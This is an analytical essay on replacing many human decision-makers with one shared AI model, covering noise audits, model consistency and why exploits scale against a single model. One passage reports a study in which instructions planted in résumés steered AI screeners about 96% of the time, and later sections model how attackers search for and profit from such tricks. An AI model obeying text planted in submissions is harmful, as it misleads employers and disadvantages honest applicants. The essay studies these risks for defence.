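# Replacing many human decision-makers with one AI model: less noise, shared exploits

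## Noise, bias and exploits: the terms of the trade-off

Employers, lenders, courts and research funders make the same kind of decision thousands of times, and for most of their history they have had to divide the work among many people. Two of these people can reach opposite verdicts on the same application, so an applicant's result depends partly on who reads it. Some organisations now give some or all of this work to a single AI model. This makes decisions more uniform, but they all share the model's weaknesses.

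Suppose a large employer receives 50,000 applications a year and divides them equally among 200 readers. One reader is too easily impressed by a certain phrase and shortlists weak candidates who use it. This affects only that reader's 250 applications, and applicants cannot know who will read theirs. Now the employer replaces all 200 readers with one language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can score résumés. An applicant's chances no longer depend on which reader they get. But if the model overrates some phrase, that phrase can help on all 50,000 applications, which makes it worth looking for.

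A shared model is one that makes or shapes the decisions of many people or organisations. By using one, the employer has gained consistency but lost the accidental protection that the readers' disagreement provided. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the size of each effect, and on whether another arrangement could keep the consistency without the shared weakness.

### Noise and bias

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. An excerpt, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compares judgments to rifle shots at a target. Shots that cluster to one side of the bull's-eye show bias, and shots that scatter widely around it show noise. In decisions, noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, and bias is the average error the judgments share. Bias in this statistical sense need not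 involve prejudice, though prejudice can cause it.

Noise is easier to detect than bias. Someone looking at the back of a target can see how scattered the shots are without knowing where the bull's-eye is. Similarly, an employer can measure noise by giving the same résumés to several readers and comparing their scores, without knowing which candidates would have done the job well. To measure bias, the employer needs to know the correct scores.

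Noise and bias combine in what Kahneman, in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, calls a "completely trivial" but extremely important equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left-hand side is the average of the squared errors of the judgments. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling and makes large errors count for more. Noise, on the right-hand side, is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how far they typically lie from their own average. Reducing noise therefore improves accuracy however large the bias is, as long as the bias doesn't change.

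The definition also limits noise to "unwanted" variation. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody should want all film reviewers to be identical. An essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the definition doesn't address who decides which variation is unwanted: if some judges are lenient and others average, why are the lenient ones the noisy ones? The objection has some force in hiring, since 200 readers with different ideas of a good engineer may pick a more varied group of engineers. It has less force where all the readers are supposed to apply the same written criteria to the same page.

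### Three kinds of noise

Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise arises because decision-makers react differently to particular features of a case. For example, one reader marks candidates down for a gap in employment, while another hardly notices gaps but dislikes frequent job changes. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions from day to day, as mood, tiredness or the weather changes. Kahneman and his co-authors count occasion noise as part of pattern noise and call the rest stable pattern noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the scheme to cancer doctors, gives a formula for the total, called system noise: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

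In an invented example, two readers each score the same two résumés out of 100, then score them again some weeks later.

| | Résumé A (true value 70) | Résumé B (true value 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 87, then 83 | 55, then 59 |
| Reader 2 | 63, then 67 | 55, then 51 |

The eight scores average 65 and the true values average 60, so the bias is 5 and its square is 25. Reader 1 averages 71 and Reader 2 averages 59. Each is 6 points from the joint average, so the level noise is 6 and its square is 36. Reader 1 also likes résumé A more than general leniency would explain. Résumé A averages 75 across both readers, so a reader who is 6 points lenient should give it 81, but Reader 1's average for it is 85, which is 4 points higher. The other three combinations of reader and résumé are also 4 points above or below what leniency would predict, so stable pattern noise is 4 and its square is 16.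 Each score is 2 points from that reader's own average for that résumé, so occasion noise is 2 and its square is 4.

Noise squared is therefore 36 + 16 + 4 = 56, and the mean squared error is 25 + 56 = 81. Squaring the eight errors directly and averaging them gives the same figure. (It comes out this neatly because the average score is 5 points too high on both résumés. Where the shared error differs from case to case, the bias has to be squared for each case and then averaged.)

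If one reader's settled views become the rule for everybody, noise falls to zero. Reader 1's rule always gives résumé A 85 and résumé B 57, which raises the mean squared error from 81 to 137. Reader 2's rule lowers it to 17. A rule that gives each résumé the average of all its scores has an error of 25. If the employer tossed a coin to decide which reader to copy, the expected error would be 77, and the saving of 4 would come entirely from removing occasion noise.

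So uniformity alone does little for accuracy. Accuracy improves when the model copies a better judge or averages many judges. Uniformity does guarantee that two people with the same résumé get the same score, which has some value for fairness even when the score is wrong.

The *Michigan Law Review* essay notes that a machine-learning model trained on inconsistent human decisions can pick up their quirks and repeat them reliably, which reduces noise but increases bias. In the example, Reader 1's special fondness for résumé A was pattern noise when Reader 1 was one of two readers, but it becomes bias on every résumé of that type once Reader 1's rule decides everything. Pattern noise is substantial. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of 134,000 grant reviews, traces disagreement mostly to how particular reviewers respond to particular applications, rather than to some reviewers being generally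 harsher.

### A model can be noisy too

When a single model decides every case, there is no level noise, since there are no other judges who could be harsher or more lenient. The model can still return different verdicts on the same case, because a language model normally writes its answer by choosing each next piece of text at random from a weighted list of options. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely option.

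Temperature zero does not remove all of the variation. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four AI judges ten times each on identical inputs at that setting. An AI judge is a language model used to score, rank or accept submissions, which in this study were other models' answers. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences that arise when the hardware processes many requests together, though Ayyagari did not isolate it. The flips were concentrated in close calls. For the main judge, they largely averaged out in the overall ranking of models, but such averaging does not help a job applicant who gets a single verdict.

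The figure is higher with ordinary random sampling and well-matched answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small, now old OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority.

All of this is more or less occasion noise, which is different from sensitivity to wording and layout. Yagubyan found that switching to a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tried. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models pairs of résumés, and all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time.

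A résumé's presentation also affects how models judge it. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote five versions of a résumé for each of 102 invented candidates, keeping the qualifications the same. They had small open models score each version separately, then compared pairs of candidates by score. Rewriting or reformatting changed between 29% and 46% of the comparisons, depending on the model. Some pairs were equally qualified, so not every change was a mistake, and larger models are probably steadier. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested AI judges on text with informal spelling and similar blemishes, and the steadiest changed only around 2% of its verdicts for any one type of blemish.

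People are noisy too, and on some tasks they are noisier than AI models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared AI judges with human voters on which of two AI systems gives better answers. For two of the five AI judges, 25 verdicts were enough to recover the human majority's preference on 22 of 23 pairs of systems, while eight of those pairs required samples of 50 or more human votes. The other three judges failed to recover the majority's preference on between 6 and 16 pairs. For many of these pairs, more verdicts would not have helped, because the judge favored the other system and repetition averages out noise but not bias.

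An applicant can learn and use a reaction to wording that recurs every time, but can do little about a decision that flips at random except apply again and hope.

### Exploits, gaming and monoculture

An exploit is a change to a submission that improves the verdict without improving what is being judged. Gaming is the wider practice of changing the features a decision rule measures to get a better result without becoming better qualified. For example, if a candidate reads that the software checks résumés for database programming and adds it without ever learning it, the candidate is gaming and the added line is the exploit. A candidate who learned the skill before listing it would have improved.

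Prompt injection, which is text placed in a submission to steer the language model that reads it, has no real counterpart with human readers. The model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé together as text, so it can treat a sentence in the résumé as an instruction. Roy and colleagues planted such instructions in résumés and found that they succeeded about 96% of the time when the system had no protection. Success fell below 6% when the system stated who could change the rules and marked the résumé as evidence only, though how well this worked varied by model. Many other exploits need no instruction, such as a padded summary or a fashionable phrase that the model overrates.

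An exploit can affect more decisions when more of them rely on the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use "monoculture" to mean that all decisions of one type rely on the same algorithm, and "polyculture" to mean that different decisions rely on different algorithms. Polyculture should also include decisions made by different people, such as the employer's 200 readers. The terms come from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole field planted with one crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first formal treatment, in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can seem like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

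Hedden and Raghavan mostly defend monoculture, and they address the worry that it gives everyone "one big target" to aim at. An earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan supports the worry. In that model, gaming one measure greatly raises the score on that measure alone, while real improvement raises every score a little, so gaming is most worthwhile when there is only one measure. Hedden and Raghavan reply that polyculture also tempts applicants, because an applicant can pick one firm and game its algorithm. They add that a monoculture could average many algorithms into one score, which would favour real improvement again. Both replies seem right about incentives. But under polyculture, an applicant who games one firm's algorithm gains an advantage only at that firm, and a single unaveraged model removes that limit.

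### Three meanings of "universal"

People who worry about shared models often call an exploit "universal", which conflates three claims that can be true or false separately.

From here on, "universal exploit" means one fixed exploit that works on nearly every case a given model decides. To show that an exploit is universal, a tester has to choose it first, then add it unchanged to many submissions that weren't used to find it. Success with a trick tailored to one résumé is not evidence of a universal exploit.

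It may instead mean that the exploit works at every organisation that uses the model. This does not follow from the claim about cases, because organisations set up the same model differently. The set-up can matter a lot, since the drop from 96% to below 6% in Roy and colleagues' study came from changes around the models, not from new models. The form of the verdict also matters. One model in the study, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72 and a version without three required qualifications 59.5, but shortlisted both every time when asked for a yes or no. A phrase worth ten points could decide the outcome at a firm that ranks candidates by score and make no difference at a firm that asks for a yes or no. Testing this claim would require trying the same exploit on the systems that different organisations actually run, with their own prompts, filters and cut-offs.

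An exploit found on one model may also work on another, which is called transfer. The only direct way to test for transfer is to try the exploit on the second model. How often two models agree on ordinary cases is only weak evidence. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models gave differing final judgments on 39% of résumés, which is a reason not to assume that an exploit that works on one will work on the others. But this disagreement doesn't prove safety, because two models can differ on which engineer is stronger and still both follow a planted sentence telling them to shortlist a candidate. Agreement is also hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that the estimated similarity between models can nearly disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline for how independent models would behave.

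## How much human decisions vary, and how much a model removes

A shared model can remove only the noise that human decisions already contain, and managers tend to misjudge how much that is. A few organisations have measured it, and most found the result surprising. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models.

### Noise audits

The usual way to measure noise is a noise audit. An organisation gives the same realistic case to people who do interchangeable work, such as underwriters or emergency doctors. Each person answers alone, with a number where possible, and the organisation compares the answers. It doesn't need to know the right answer to do this.

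The audit only works if people answer independently. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony points out that when a boss gives an estimate first, everyone else gradually moves towards it. Most companies make judgments roughly this way, so they rarely see how much their staff disagree.

The best-known audit took place at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same cases. Executives there expected the quotes to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. This figure is the gap between two underwriters' quotes divided by their average. For example, quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 average $10,000 and differ by 55%. In a passage quoted in Arnold Kling's review for Econlib, *Noise* reports that 828 senior executives from many industries were later asked about judgments of this kind, and their median guess was also 10%.

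Sibony describes a similar audit at an investment firm. The firm gave all its analysts the same accounts for one company and asked them to value it. The analysts were meant to use the same methods, but the valuations of any two differed by 44% on average.

These errors cost money and don't cancel out, because an underwriter who quotes too much loses the customer and one who quotes too little takes on the risk at a loss. Still, the authors name neither company, so outsiders can't check the data. Some of the scatter in audits may also come from the scale. Sunstein's *Noisy law scaling without a modulus* argues that judgments in units such as money vary a lot when people have no reference point, even if they don't disagree about anything meaningful. That is probably a bigger problem for jury awards than for insurance premiums, since underwriters see other premiums every day.

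Sibony also says that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects actual performance and that the rest is noise. He counts each manager's personal reaction to each employee as noise, but some of that might be real information, if people work better for some managers than for others.

### Courts and clinics

Kling also quotes the book on a 1977 survey by William Austin and Thomas Williams, in which 47 judges recommended sentences for the same cases. For one burglary, the recommendations ranged from thirty days and a $100 fine to five years in prison. This range depends on the two most extreme judges, so it is a poor measure of how far apart two typical judges would be.

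Real court decisions are harder to compare, because two judges almost never decide the same case. In a blog review of the book *Noise*, Peter (2021) repeats its figures for asylum, where an applicant's chance of success could be as low as 5% or as high as 88%, depending on the judge. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared decisions on pairs of similar cases. Most judges decided both cases in a pair the same way between 60% and 80% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Two different judges agreed only slightly more often than chance. Some of the paired cases must have differed in ways that justified different outcomes, so these figures probably overstate the noise.

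A change in the law provides better evidence than a one-off survey because it allows a comparison of the same courts with and without a binding rule. The United States introduced sentencing guidelines for federal judges in 1984 and made them advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its earlier level and that the judges were happier.

Doctors disagree even when they apply a written standard. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with the two résumé readers, a model's accuracy would depend on which clinician it copied.

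### Do rules beat experts?

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which formulas, often very crude ones, usually predicted at least as well as clinicians. *Noise* emphasizes this research and recommends replacing some judgments with rules. Kahneman gave Nesterak the example of the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's health by adding up points for a few signs such as heart rate. He says it removes noise among physicians almost perfectly.

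When a rule beats an expert, the gain can come from less noise, less bias or better use of information. Bail decisions show how hard it is to separate these. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses an algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that predicts which defendants will commit crimes if released. The strictest judges are reluctant to release any defendant, whatever the risk. If they jailed the same number of people but chose them by risk, the reduction in crime would be 75.8% larger, or they could keep the present reduction while jailing only 48.2% as many people.

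The article attributes the algorithm's advantage to its being less biased and "not at all noisy", but doesn't say how much each contributes. At least some of the gain must come from reduced bias, because the article also identifies a shared tendency among judges to give too much weight to the current charge. The estimates also depend on an assumption about the people judges jailed, since nobody can observe the crimes they would have committed if released.

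Fitting a formula to one person's judgments isolates the effect of noise more neatly. Suppose an employer fits a formula to one reader's past scores for several hundred résumés. The formula keeps the reader's usual weights for experience and education, including any mistaken ones, but drops the day-to-day variation. If it then predicts job performance better than the reader does, the improvement must come from consistency, or from dropping complicated reactions that were doing more harm than good, because the formula doesn't correct the reader's biases. Peter notes that the book favours rules of this type, inferred by watching what human judges are trying to do.

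*Bias, Information, Noise*, a forecasting study that Peter cites, comes closest to a direct estimate of how much noise reduction contributes to rules' success. It found that even when people set out to reduce bias, most of the benefit came from reducing noise. But it studied human forecasters who were getting better, not the effect of replacing them with a rule. Noise reduction is clearly part of why rules do well, but there is no good figure for how large a part.

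Rules also have drawbacks. Kling sees a tension in the book's advice to recruit open-minded people and then bind them with tight guidelines, which such people may dislike. Peter sorts the objections that the book lists into two main groups, those about the expense of reducing noise and those about people's dignity. He expects the first group to look fairly petty if anyone measured the cost of noise properly, and he accepts that dignity has some value, though not unlimited value. A predictable rule is also easier to game, which is one argument for keeping some randomness.

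### Criticism of *Noise*

In *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with Sood that capricious judgment deserves a book and that the recommendations in *Noise* rest on a selective and uncritical reading of weak research. His example is a study claiming that calorie labels affect diners more when they read the label before the name of the dish. Gelman also complains that Kahneman and his co-authors seem not to know the older work on variation in statistics and economics.

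A well-known study of parole decisions, which reported that judges became harsher the longer they went without a meal, has similar problems. The economist John Kay says in his *Book Review* that this finding did not survive further scrutiny. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on AI and legal interpretation, cites the reply by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who argued that the original analysis had overlooked other factors. These criticisms weaken the evidence for occasion noise in courts, but they don't affect the audits, which measure differences between people who judge the same case.

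Kay's main objection is to the book's comparison of judgments to shots at a target, because he thinks sentencing has no bullseye. A sentence is supposed to deter, punish, reform and keep the offender off the streets, and reasonable judges weigh these aims differently. If two judges disagree, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and the average of all judges' sentences has no special authority.

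He is right that the error equation is of little use when there is no true value, but the unfairness remains. A defendant who gets five years when another judge would have given thirty days has had bad luck with the court's schedule, and a debate about the purpose of punishment does not help him. If the aims of sentencing are open to debate, a legislature can debate them and set a common policy.

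Kay makes the same argument about insurance, where nobody knows the correct premium even after the policy ends. He adds that customers shop around, so an insurer tends to win the business it has underpriced. But that seems to make noise worse for the insurer, because if its underwriters' quotes vary at random, customers will accept the low ones and reject the high ones.

His best point may be that uniform decisions limit learning. Societies and markets improve partly because people try different things, and an organisation that makes every decision the same way has less chance to discover that another way was better. This is a real drawback in medicine. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* points out that doctors often can't check whether a treatment decision was right, because they never see what the alternative would have done for that patient. If all doctors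 made the same choice, they would have even less to compare.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) also provides direct evidence that a model can erase reasonable disagreement. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The examiners and models agreed where the regulations specified how to grade. But the regulations did not specify how to assess the reasoning, and on this the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Of the 26 models, 22 gave grades in or near the majority's range. Only one came close to the minority reading, and it did not do so consistently.

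An exam board that chose its AI judge by how closely it agreed with the human panel would therefore adopt the majority reading without deciding to. That might be the right policy, but a noise audit would record it only as an improvement.

### How noisy language models are

A fixed formula is free of noise because it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs. Language models' answers can vary, but they vary less than people's on most of the tasks where researchers have compared the two. Defenders of algorithms often describe them as free of noise. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that they "will eliminate the noise", and *Governing by Algorithm?* (Sunstein, 2022) makes a similar case for using them in government agencies, while accepting that they can perpetuate discrimination.

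Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) made one of the more detailed comparisons in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*. They used an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or the seller's minimum price if that is higher. If no bid reaches the minimum, the item goes unsold. The seller sets this minimum, called the reserve price, before seeing the bids. Three models, all old by now, played the seller for 60 rounds. Each model played 40 sellers with different personal profiles, and the researchers compared the results with those of 40 people.

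| Seller | Average profit per round | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16 | 12 |
| People | 32.8 | 27 | 23 |

The models earned about as much as people, or slightly more, but their prices varied only a third to a half as much as people's. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the results correlated above 0.99 with the first run, and changing the temperature made little difference. When a model was shown half of a person's decisions and told to imitate them, it still reproduced only part of the human variation.

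In the auction, the bidders mostly determine the final price, so many different reserve prices earn roughly the same amount, and similar profits don't prove similar skill. Some of the human variation was also closer to bias than to noise. People kept raising their reserve prices as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 on average with ten bidders, while the models levelled off between 20 and 26. Feng and colleagues treat the human pattern as a systematic departure from the best strategy. In a second task, ordering newspapers before knowing the demand, the models stayed close to the theoretical optimum, while people again varied widely.

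*Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, NTU's summary of the same research, adds that models react sharply to small changes in a situation, often more than humans do. The auction results don't fit this claim well, since models reacted less than people did when there were more than four bidders. Other studies suggest that the claim holds for some models and not others. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave risky choices to 20 models and found two groups. Conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the wording stressed gains or losses, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were not.

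Models also differ in how much informal spelling and slang affect their decisions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* found that colloquial wording changed 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, compared with about 2% for the steadiest model, and that newer or larger models generally did better. But Roy and colleagues found that the order of two résumés strongly affected some recent models.

In medicine, *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how physicians and models rated preventive measures for two patients. When the visit was long, the median standard deviation of the physicians' ratings was 0.77 for one patient and 0.86 for the other, against 0.40 and 0.42 for the models. When the visit was short, the physicians' medians rose to 1.39 and 1.33 and the models' to 0.55 and 0.53. The models had roughly a quarter of the physicians' noise in long visits and a sixth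 in short ones, measured by the square of the standard deviation, which is how noise adds to mean squared error.

Less variation did not always mean safer decisions. In the cardiovascular study, five of the eleven models matched or beat the clinicians' combined score, but several models sometimes placed a patient two risk levels away from the correct one, which no clinician did. A hospital that cares mainly about avoiding the worst mistakes could reasonably prefer the clinicians, even though their decisions vary more.

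Comparisons with a human consensus also need care. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts barely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.158 between pairs. An AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average. The second figure is more than four times the first, partly because averaging 16 people's scores removes much of the noise in each person's. Any judge would therefore agree more with the average than with a single expert. If the experts are statistically interchangeable, each should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The model's correlation is still about twice that.

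The legal evidence is more mixed. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, sympathy did not affect the model, though it had slightly influenced the human judges. In another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner thinks this consistency may also be a weakness. A judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic defendant could be adding noise or using discretion well.

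Models are less steady when the law is unclear. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested leading models on 500 difficult questions based on cases in which the judges had split, and found that the answers depended partly on chance. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) had 15 models act as sentencing judges and measured an average inconsistency of over 15% at temperature zero. It also found significant unfairness in 14 of the 15. If a court system adopted one of those 14, the unfairness would no longer depend on which judge a defendant got.

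Models aren't always more consistent than people. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked a frontier model and human experts to write code for a data analysis. The experts did better on average and varied less. Unlike the auction, this task requires a long series of choices, and different early choices can lead to very different results.

An organisation can reduce a model's random variation by asking it the same question several times and taking the majority verdict. The small models that Yagubyan tested needed 11 repeats on average for a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 repeats, and 15 for the least stable questions. This costs much less than hiring 11 more readers, and most cases don't need it, because the median question had a flip rate of only 4% to 6%. For a minority of questions, though, the verdicts were close to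 random.

Repeating a model's judgments does not reduce the differences between models, which can be larger than the variation within one model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three AI judges score the same outputs and repeated the scoring ten times to check its stability. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times the standard deviation within one judge. Ayyagari checked 15 expected rankings of one model over another. Twelve held up every time the main judge repeated its verdicts, but only eight held up with every judge that assessed them. An employer that replaces its readers with one model therefore removes most of the noise, but who benefits still depends on which model it chooses, and changing supplier could reverse some of the results.

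## Why a trick that fools a shared model works on every case

An employer that replaces 200 readers with one model gets decisions that agree with each other, including when they are wrong. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, illustrates the danger by comparing two kinds of lock. A burglar who picks one mechanical lock has to start again on the next, even if it has the same design. Someone who finds a flaw in an electronic hotel lock can make a card that opens every door and pass the method on to people with no skill.

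A shared model can be much more exploitable than a group of human readers even when it is exactly as hard to fool as each of them. The numbers used to show this below are invented unless a source is named.

### The same average damage, with a wider spread

Suppose 200 weak candidates add the same trick to their résumés, and each résumé goes to a different reader. The trick has a 5% chance of fooling each reader, regardless of whether it fools the others. On average it fools 10 of the 200 readers, and the chance that it fools more than 20 is about one in a thousand.

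Now one model reads all 200 résumés. Any one trick also has a 5% chance of fooling the model, but it works on either every résumé or none. The expected damage is still 5% of 200, or 10 résumés, but the actual damage is either 0 or 200.

The spread follows from a standard formula. Count each case as 1 if the trick works and 0 if it doesn't, so that the total is the number of cases fooled. With N cases and a probability p of success in each, one case has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of these N variances, plus a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of cases. If r is the correlation between any two cases, each covariance is r × p(1 − p), and the total comes to:

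variance = N p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

The variance is 9.5 for the independent readers, where r is 0, and 1,900 for the model, where r is 1, so the standard deviations are about 3 and 44. r also determines how likely a trick that has worked on one case is to work on another. That chance is p + r(1 − p), which is still 5% for the readers but 100% for the model.

Schneier makes the same distinction with insurance. House fires strike a few homes in a town each year, while a flood strikes all of them or none, and insurers can handle both. A large employer could probably tolerate getting many bad shortlists at once every so often, if the shortlists were no worse on average.

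Some organisations can't absorb a very bad quarter, though, and for them the spread matters in itself. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student's prize essay, applies this formula to employees who all defer to the same AI system. In a simulation of 200 employees, average errors fell by 38% while losses in the worst quarters rose by 56%. These simulated figures depend on an assumption that the AI is least reliable in the quarters when business conditions are worst.

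### What testing adds

So far the candidates have picked their trick blindly. But as Schneier points out, attackers examine a system for flaws and keep using a flaw until somebody fixes it.

Suppose an attacker tests 50 unrelated tricks before using any of them. The chance that all 50 fail against the model is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so there is a 92% chance that at least one works. If one does, it works on all 200 résumés, so the expected number of résumés that fool the model rises from 10 to about 185.

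Testing helps much less against the readers. Tricks fool an average of 10 readers each, with a standard deviation of 3. The best of 50 tricks will usually be a bit more than two standard deviations above the average, fooling about 17 readers. An untested trick does the same average damage in both systems, but a tested one does about eleven times as much damage to the model.

An attacker can drop a trick that fails, having lost only the effort of testing it, and keep reusing one that works on every case. An attacker who can search for tricks therefore benefits from variance in how many cases a trick fools, and the organisation's expected loss goes up.

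Economists have known a general version of this for decades. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher who pays to open boxes with unknown rewards and can keep only the best one. Each box has a reservation price, the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent about opening that box. Weitzman proved that spreading out a box's possible rewards without changing their average raises this price.

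In the example, suppose a test costs as much as one fooled case is worth. Against the model, each trick has a 5% chance of working on all 200 cases and otherwise works on none. The reservation price z is the value at which the expected gain above z equals the cost of a test. This gives 0.05 × (200 − z) = 1, so z is 180 and the attacker should keep testing until a trick works. Against the readers, z is between 10 and 11, so the attacker should stop at the first trick that fools at least 11 of them. Weitzman's boxes are independent, so his analysis leaves out attackers who learn from their failures. Learning would probably help more against the model, since it is the same target every time.

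The comparison also overstates how well an attacker would do against the readers. To find out which of 50 tricks fools the most readers, the attacker would have to try each one on all 200, which takes 10,000 tests. With only 50 tests, the attacker could probably find a trick that fools one particular reader, but it would fool only 5% of the others, or about 11 readers in total.

The 92% figure assumes that the tricks are unrelated. If they are ten versions each of five ideas, and versions of the same idea succeed or fail together, the chance of finding one that works is only 23%. The figure also depends on how robust the model is. If each trick has a 0.1% chance of working, 50 tests find one that works about 5% of the time. But this low success rate protects the employer only if testing is expensive or risky, because 3,000 tests would raise the chance to 95%.

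### What an exploit is worth

Most applicants want one job and would not pay for thousands of tests. The search makes more sense for someone who can use the result many times, such as a résumé-writing service. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for what an attack on software is worth:

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding and developing the exploit

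The cost of finding a trick is paid once, while the gain grows with the number of cases. A trick that costs $5,000 to find and earns $20 per use pays for itself after 250 uses. In the example from the start, a trick that fools one reader could barely break even in a year, because that reader handles only 250 applications, while the model handles 50,000.

Popular systems may be harder to break, but not by enough to cancel the advantage of reaching more people. Carlini and colleagues argue that an exploit for an application with 10 million users costs much more to develop than one for an application with 10,000 users, but not 1,000 times more. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker has to find victims who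 are worth much more than average. A trick designed for one particular reader is a targeted attack, and few entry-level jobs are valuable enough to justify the effort.

Cheaper searching would weaken this protection. Carlini and colleagues mainly argue that language models make it profitable to look for flaws in little-used software and to tailor attacks to each victim. It could likewise become profitable to look for flaws in each of the different AI models that organisations use. If 20 employers use 20 unrelated models, an attacker needs about 1,000 tests instead of 50. Those tests would cost about $100,000 at $100 each, but only about $10 at a cent each. Human readers are better protected, because testing a trick on them still requires sending a real application and waiting for an answer.

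Two things limit how much a résumé service can earn. The number of interviews is usually fixed, so if every candidate uses the same trick and it adds the same number of points to each score, the ranking is the same as if no one had used it. Heavy use also makes a trick easier to spot, because an employer is likely to notice when hundreds of résumés contain the same odd sentence.

The damage also depends on how long the exploit lasts. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 applications each year (2%) come from weak candidates who use the trick. If it works on the model, the employer wastes 1,000 interviews a year, or about 83 a month. The best of 50 tricks against the readers fools 17 of the 200, which wastes 85 interviews a year. A working exploit therefore does about as much damage against the model in a month as the best exploit does against the readers in a year. If the employer finds and fixes the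 weakness in less than a month, the model wastes fewer interviews that year than the readers would, unless the attacker finds another trick.

The employer can fix the problem quickly only if it notices the trick. With 200 readers, a second reader will often disagree with one who was fooled, which alerts the employer, but a second copy of the model will nearly always repeat the mistake. *Scaling Sameness*, Gradient Institute's explainer on systems of several AI agents, warns that one malicious prompt can make every agent built on the same model fail together, which looks like agreement to a human supervisor. A noise audit would also miss the failure because it measures only disagreement.

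There is little evidence on how long exploits of AI judges keep working. The nearest comparison is the underground market for software exploits. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) found that criminals replaced their exploits more slowly than people often assumed, which suggests that old exploits kept working for some time, though software from 2017 is only loosely comparable to language models.

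The employer can also try to catch the attacker during the search. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models attackers who risk detection at every attempt. If the employer in the running example notices 5% of failed tests and shuts out whoever sent them, the chance that the attacker finds a working trick within 50 tests falls from 92% to 51%. But the employer can notice only tests run on its own system. If it uses a commercial model, the attacker can buy access to the same model and test tricks in private. Those tests will mislead the attacker only where the employer's instructions or filters change the outcome.

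### When one success is enough

The attacker in these examples wants to succeed in as many cases as possible. An attacker who needs only one success may do better against independent readers.

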